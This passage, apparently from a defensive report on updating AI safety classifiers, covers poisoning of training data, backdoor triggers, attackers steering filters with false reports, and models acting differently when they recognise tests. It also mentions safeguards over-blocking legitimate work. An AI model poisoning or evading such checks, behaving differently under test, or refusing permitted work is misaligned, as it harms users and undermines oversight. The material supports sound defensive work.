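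Suppose also that the share of harmless questions blocked each week equals the share of all lock questions recorded as harmful the week before. This is a crude rule, but it shows the pattern:

| Week | Harmless questions sent | Wrongly blocked | Share wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 129 | 14% |
| 3 | 771 | 145 | 19% |
| 4 | 626 | 149 | 24% |
| 5 | 478 | 140 | 29% |

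In week 5, the classifier is stricter than ever, but it wrongly blocks fewer questions because so few people still ask. A team that watched only the number of complaints would think the problem was easing.

People who reword their questions can also distort the record. The original question stays in the data labeled as harmful, and a reviewer may mistake the second attempt for an attacker's search for wording that works.

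The same distortion affects any test drawn from these records. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) also describes this problem in systems that recommend films or products.

No AI developer appears to have published measurements of this effect over several releases. The simplest protection is to have people check a random sample of blocked prompts and correct the labels. Harmless examples from a fixed collection such as WildChat also help, because they remain available even if a newer classifier drives users away, but they gradually become outdated.

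### Updating quickly or slowly

Stein and colleagues argue that a quick response can matter more than an accurate one. They compare a filter that wrongly flags 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, with one that wrongly flags 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If these rates apply to the affected users, the quick filter makes 20 mistakes and the more accurate one makes 1,000. Phishing spreads fast because each stolen account can be used to steal others. A jailbreak can also spread quickly once someone posts it online, but may not if its inventor keeps it secret.

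*JailbreaksOverTime* also provides some evidence for frequent updates. With one week of human labels and a false positive rate of 0.3%, the self-labelling detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 4.4% when retrained monthly. Retraining every two months was no better than never retraining. With a month of human labels, however, monthly updates did as well as weekly ones in the last month of the data, so more human labels at the start can make up for slower updates.

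Fast updates leave less time to catch poisoned examples, which is already a problem for rapid response in a single round. They also let an attacker find out sooner whether the poisoning worked. If a company releases a classifier every day but trains on a week of logs, the data includes users' responses to seven versions. The company should record which version handled each conversation, or it may mistake a response to an old classifier for a new trend.

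Some teams retrain only when a *drift detector*, software that looks for changes in incoming data, raises an alarm. Attackers can target the detector too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so a team has to test the classifier and detector together.

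A sensible compromise is to block a dangerous new technique quickly with a narrow, temporary rule, and add examples of it to the permanent training data only after people have checked them. The developer can then respond within hours without letting unchecked text influence every later version of the model.

Defenders can also slow attackers down. Facebook sometimes hid suspected phishers' messages from everyone except the sender, so that the phishers would take longer to notice the filter. A chatbot can't easily hide a refusal, but its owner can withhold the classifier's scores and limit how many attempts each account can make.

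### Attackers who tried to steer Gmail's filter

Gmail provides the clearest documented case of attackers trying to change a filter already in use. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They hoped the filter would learn from these reports and let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

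Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attacks worked, even briefly. Google combined its classifiers with other systems, such as sender reputation, so misleading one classifier might not have been enough. Facebook also found attackers trying to manipulate its user reports, and responded by limiting the number of reports and giving more weight to reports from people with a good record.

There appears to be no public account of anyone steering a chatbot's safety classifier in this way over several releases. Gmail's "not spam" button let the spammers label their own messages, which jailbreakers usually can't do with their prompts. A chatbot company would give attackers much the same power if it let users appeal blocked prompts and trained on those appeals without checking them.

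## Testing an update before release and undoing a bad one

The spammers who sent false reports to Gmail could succeed only if Google trained a classifier on those reports and then released it. To stop such an update, Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label correctly before launch. A chatbot developer can also replay old attacks, test harmless requests subject by subject, run the new version alongside the old one without showing users its output, and release it to a few users first. If a bad update is released anyway, the developer needs a way to undo it.

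### Test data that users can't influence

The first test should use examples that staff or contractors wrote, or that the team collected before the period the training data covers. Otherwise an attacker may corrupt the test along with the training data. If harmless law questions labelled "harmful" end up in both, every blocked law question in the test will count as a success.

A fixed test catches broad damage, such as a classifier that blocks a third of harmless requests after an update. But it covers only what its writers thought of, and it goes out of date. Developers also tend to adjust a classifier until it passes, which makes the score a poor predictor of how the classifier will handle new traffic. If the test is public, attackers can read it and target a subject it leaves out.

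Tests of resistance to attack need the same care. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks written by other models, and took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. But OpenAI published only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether Astra did worse against the unfamiliar attacker.

### Replaying past attacks

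A *regression test* checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. For a safety classifier, the team replays jailbreaks that earlier versions blocked, which catches the forgetting that retraining only on recent traffic can cause. The team should score each technique separately, as Sangfor does when it rejects an update that loses more than five points on any old threat.

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described regression testing to make sure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". The OpenAI system card then reported "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". The second statement is narrower, and OpenAI doesn't define "material" or disclose how many jailbreaks it replayed or what share of the known ones they were.

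A model can pass a regression test and still be vulnerable to a new attack. OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Replaying old attacks also won't reveal a backdoor unless the attacks contain the feature that triggers it. A team can look for a backdoor by making harmless changes to the attacks' topics, names and formats, and checking whether any single change makes many of them succeed. OpenAI tested systematic variations of established attacks and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark, but it hasn't described the variations.

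### Why totals hide a blocked subject

A *slice* is a part of the traffic, such as one subject, language or file format, that a developer measures separately. Suppose again that law questions make up 0.2% of harmless traffic. If a poisoned classifier blocks 98% of them, as one did in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the overall refusal rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points (0.2% × 98%). This is about half the 0.38-point rise that *Constitutional Classifiers* presented as practical for deployment. At that share, the sample used to measure the 0.38-point rise would contain only about ten conversations about law.

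The total flag rate becomes more useful as classifiers improve. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so an extra 0.2 points would raise its rate fivefold, to 0.25%. But an attacker who chose a slice of traffic a tenth as large would raise the rate only to 0.07%.

Damage to other subjects could also reveal the attack. If the damage to all other traffic matched the 4.7% average that Huang and colleagues measured on exam questions outside the target, the total would rise by nearly five points. However, some of their attacks did much less damage outside the target.

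An update that no attacker has influenced can also improve a model's overall results while making them worse in one area. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in biology, the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the models with their safeguards on and found a larger increase, from 1% to 4.7%. Astra is also much better than its predecessor at refusing harmful biology requests, so OpenAI may have judged the trade-off worthwhile. The overall refusal rate alone would not have shown the increase in biology.

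A slice can also be a group of accounts. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter rules to accounts it judges to be higher risk. In cybersecurity, these rules forbid most requests that could serve either attack or defence, while the standard policy typically allows them. A tester with an ordinary account would never see this behaviour, so the developer has to test both sets of rules. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts fall under the stricter rules, how many of those belong to people who have done nothing wrong, or how often Astra refuses those people's requests.

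### How many harmless examples each slice needs

If a classifier blocks none of *n* harmless test examples, its true false positive rate may still be above zero. A classifier with a false positive rate of *p* passes all *n* examples with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To rule out a rate above 1%, a team needs about 300 examples with no false positives, or about 475 if it allows one.

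| Harmless examples per slice, none blocked | Highest rate not ruled out | Examples needed for 300 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 90,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900,000 |

Checking 90,000 examples at a minute each would take one reviewer about 37 working weeks. The team can reuse the examples for later updates, but it has to keep them current and exclude them from the training data.

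When a team tests many slices, some can pass by luck. If all 300 slices had a true false-positive rate of 1%, about 15 would pass. To be 95% confident about every slice at once, the team would need roughly 870 examples in each, or 260,000 in total. Requiring zero false positives also rejects good classifiers. At the original sample size, about a quarter of the slices would fail even if the true rate were 0.1%, so a sensible rule has to allow a few false positives and send doubtful slices for further testing.

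Catching poisoning takes far fewer examples because its effects are large. The least successful subject attack in *Rapid Poison* still produced a false positive rate of 47%, and a test with ten examples would miss a fault that large less than once in 500 times. With the examples needed to test 300 slices thoroughly, a team could test 9,000 slices using ten examples each. It would make sense to test common or sensitive subjects thoroughly and a very long list of others with ten examples each.

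No list of traffic slices is complete, though, and an attacker needs only one that the team left out. A team that divides its traffic by subject may never notice that the classifier blocks one file format or a competitor's name. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 100 subjects, 20 languages and five formats make 10,000 slices.

### Running the new version silently

In a *silent run*, also called a dark launch or shadow deployment, the new classifier runs on live traffic but can't block anything. The team reviews the prompts that the new and current classifiers label differently, which can reveal a slice of traffic that nobody had listed.

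Suppose a day's traffic includes one million harmless conversations, of which 2,000 are about law. Among the conversations the old classifier allowed, the new one blocks 1,960 about law and about 500 on other subjects, or 0.05% of the rest. The overall refusal rate rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but about four in five of the newly blocked conversations are about law, so a reviewer who read 50 of them would see the problem immediately.

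The team should also read prompts that the old classifier blocked and the new one lets through, since these may include attacks. A silent run won't reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits for the release before using it. It also can't show how users will respond to the new classifier, because they don't know it exists, and it can't cover traffic that the developer can't inspect.

A test has to run for some time to catch rare uses. Anthropic ran its 2026 system silently for a month, but that is far too long when a dangerous jailbreak is spreading, and an urgent update may get only a few hours. Some uses are also seasonal, so a September test of any reasonable length will miss a tax question that people ask in April.

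A new chat model is harder to test this way because it has to write a reply, not just a verdict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a substitute in which the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The company then looks for bad behaviour in the new replies and estimates how often it will occur after release.

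OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. The method's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the change better than OpenAI's tests made of difficult prompts did.

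Making the simulated conversations realistic also helps, because models often behave differently when they recognize a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%). It recognized traditional tests nearly every time.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a backdoor that only its owner knows how to trigger could be far rarer. The results also need the same breakdown as refusal rates. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, on 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks. Minor misbehaviour was less common overall than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for moving data out of a system increased.

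### Releasing in stages

A *staged release* gives the update to a small share of users first. It is the first check that can show how people respond when the new classifier blocks them. If 1% of the million conversations go to the poisoned classifier, it will block about 20 law questions a day. If one in 50 blocked users complains, the company will receive one complaint every two or three days, which staff could easily dismiss.

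If the developer chooses the 1% by assigning whole accounts at random, a business that sends every request in one unusual format has a 99% chance of being left out. If the update mishandles that format, the developer would then find out only after releasing it to everyone. Assigning individual conversations avoids this, but users may find that the same question works one minute and fails the next.

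Some staged releases are meant to limit who can misuse a model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers. But carefully chosen testers can't show how often the safeguards will interrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that this might happen during legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity.

Users can report a wrongly blocked request only if they know about it. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced AI models, then told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. Users can complain quickly when visible safeguards go wrong. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes users reporting a surge of false positives after the company updated a classifier. Such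 complaints show that something has changed, but not how often false positives occur or why.

### Rolling back

*Rolling back* an update means restoring the previous version. The developer should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback and who can order it. Bursztein recommends having controls ready to delay or halt processing while engineers investigate.

A rollback can be quick when the fault is obvious. On January 14, 2026, an update left Anthropic with too little computing capacity for two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), the company reversed the update and service returned to normal within about four hours. A bad safety update can take much longer to notice than an engineering fault like this one. Even after OpenAI recognized the flattery in its 2025 GPT-4o update, restoring the old version took about a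 day.

A restored version has to work with the rest of the system. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read a model's internal activity, and the company trains them separately for each model. A team that restores an old chat model may therefore also have to restore the classifier trained for it, along with the old thresholds and written rules.

Rolling back an update also restores any vulnerability it fixed. If Anthropic had withdrawn its June 2026 classifier, programmers would have had fewer interruptions, but the technique reported by Amazon would have worked again. A team can restore the old classifier and add a narrow temporary rule to block the attack that the update was meant to stop. It must also remove the bad examples from the training data, or the next retraining will reintroduce the fault.

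### Finding the examples responsible

To find the examples that caused the fault, the team needs *provenance records*, which link each training example to its origin. A useful record includes the original submission, a coded identifier for the account, the date, the label and who assigned it. For a synthetic variant, it should also name the reference attack and the model that rewrote it. The team also has to know which versions of the classifier were trained on the example.

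With these records, the team can investigate the law questions fairly easily. It searches the harmful examples for anything about law and finds 60. It then uses the records to trace them to 18 submissions and the accounts that sent them. The team can then examine everything else from those accounts, including examples that went into earlier versions. Without the records, it could delete the 60 examples but would miss the other damage. The company should restrict who can connect an identifier to a person.

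Searching by subject fails when the harmful examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead compares examples by their *gradients*, which describe how training on each one would adjust the model's parameters. If a training example and a bad reply would push the parameters in similar directions, the example may have contributed to that reply.

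A full gradient is as large as the model, so the method uses only the last four blocks of the network. It reduces the gradient in each layer to two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity between a training example *a* and a bad reply *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = Σ (*uₐ* · *u_b*) × (*vₐ* · *v_b*)

where the sum runs over the layers, and each dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.

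The team tested this on models that had learned to write insecure code and had then begun giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The method had to pick out the 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 similar but secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, compared with 50% for guessing.

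If 60 bad examples were hidden among 5,940 good ones, an average of about 800 good examples would rank above each bad one with the better result, and about 2,350 with the weaker one. Investigators can use the ranking to decide where to start reading, but using it to delete examples automatically would remove many good ones.

The method takes little compute, at least with a small model. Processing 939,343 examples with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 61 minutes on eight H100 AI chips. The higher accuracy, 86.5%, came from a different experiment, which used a 24-billion-parameter model.

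### Removing examples and retraining

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether removing the suspect data helps. They deleted the 20% of examples in a public training set whose gradients were closest to those of known unsafe replies, then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated jailbreak method fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose which 20% to delete by reading the text, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%. The models mostly kept their other abilities.

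The study is good evidence that an example can weaken safety without looking harmful. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and records of failed computer programs, and nobody had planted any of it. The study didn't test deliberately poisoned user data or a safety classifier. Its method also needs examples of the bad behaviour for comparison. A team can easily collect wrongly blocked law questions, but it has no such examples for a backdoor it hasn't discovered.

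After deleting the suspect examples and every variant made from them, the team should retrain from a version that was never trained on them, since further training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. The team should also train a comparison version after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples instead. If the model passes the law questions only when the suspect examples are removed, those examples probably caused the fault. Retraining a small classifier may take a few hours, but retraining a large chat model could be too expensive to do more than once, if at all.

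The team must then check that the repair hasn't overcorrected. After rewriting the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026, Anthropic verified that the new version allowed more harmless requests while still generally blocking harmful ones and professional research with possible harmful uses.

### Telling poisoning from ordinary error

The pattern of wrong blocks is the first clue to their cause. A classifier that is merely too cautious usually makes more mistakes on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. It might block many questions about viruses, fewer about cell biology and almost none about contracts. If a classifier blocks nearly every contract question but handles virus questions normally, excessive caution probably isn't the cause.

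The records may offer stronger evidence. Variants of a jailbreak should resemble the original. If a variant recorded as coming from a request for malware is an exam question about contracts, that suggests someone hijacked the model writing the variants. Submissions from new accounts that share odd wording and arrived within a few hours are also suspicious. Ordinary errors tend to come from many unrelated people, or to begin when the company changed its rules or hired new reviewers.

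None of these signs is conclusive. Hundreds of honest users may copy the same jailbreak from a website, and a patient attacker can spread submissions over months and many accounts. Investigators also can't safely blame whoever benefits. Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content to hide their tracks or get Google to punish an innocent user. If a model suddenly starts refusing requests that mention a company, that company's competitor may have had nothing to do with it. Investigators can often show which examples caused a fault, but not that anyone intended it.

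### Why outsiders can seldom check

Developers rarely publish the figures that would let outsiders judge an update. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for its June 2026 classifier. A US government centre tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong, but that doesn't show how often they block harmless work. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5 blocked so much at first that this was an easy standard to meet.

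Outsiders can measure some of this. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published on a personal website, describes sending the model harmless exam questions from many subjects and counting refusals. It notes that its rates are a snapshot, since Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point about test scores, which the safeguards can lower. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

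Looking for bad replies in realistic conversations is harder without a company's logs. When OpenAI repeated its simulations with 100,000 public WildChat conversations, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to notice a large change in a common behaviour, but not to find a rare behaviour.

Even perfect measurements from outside wouldn't reveal why a chatbot's behavior changed. A law firm could prove that the chatbot had begun refusing its questions, and perhaps on which day. But the firm would need the previous classifier, the training examples and the records of who supplied them to find out whether the developer had become more cautious, a reviewer had made a mistake or an attacker had poisoned the data.
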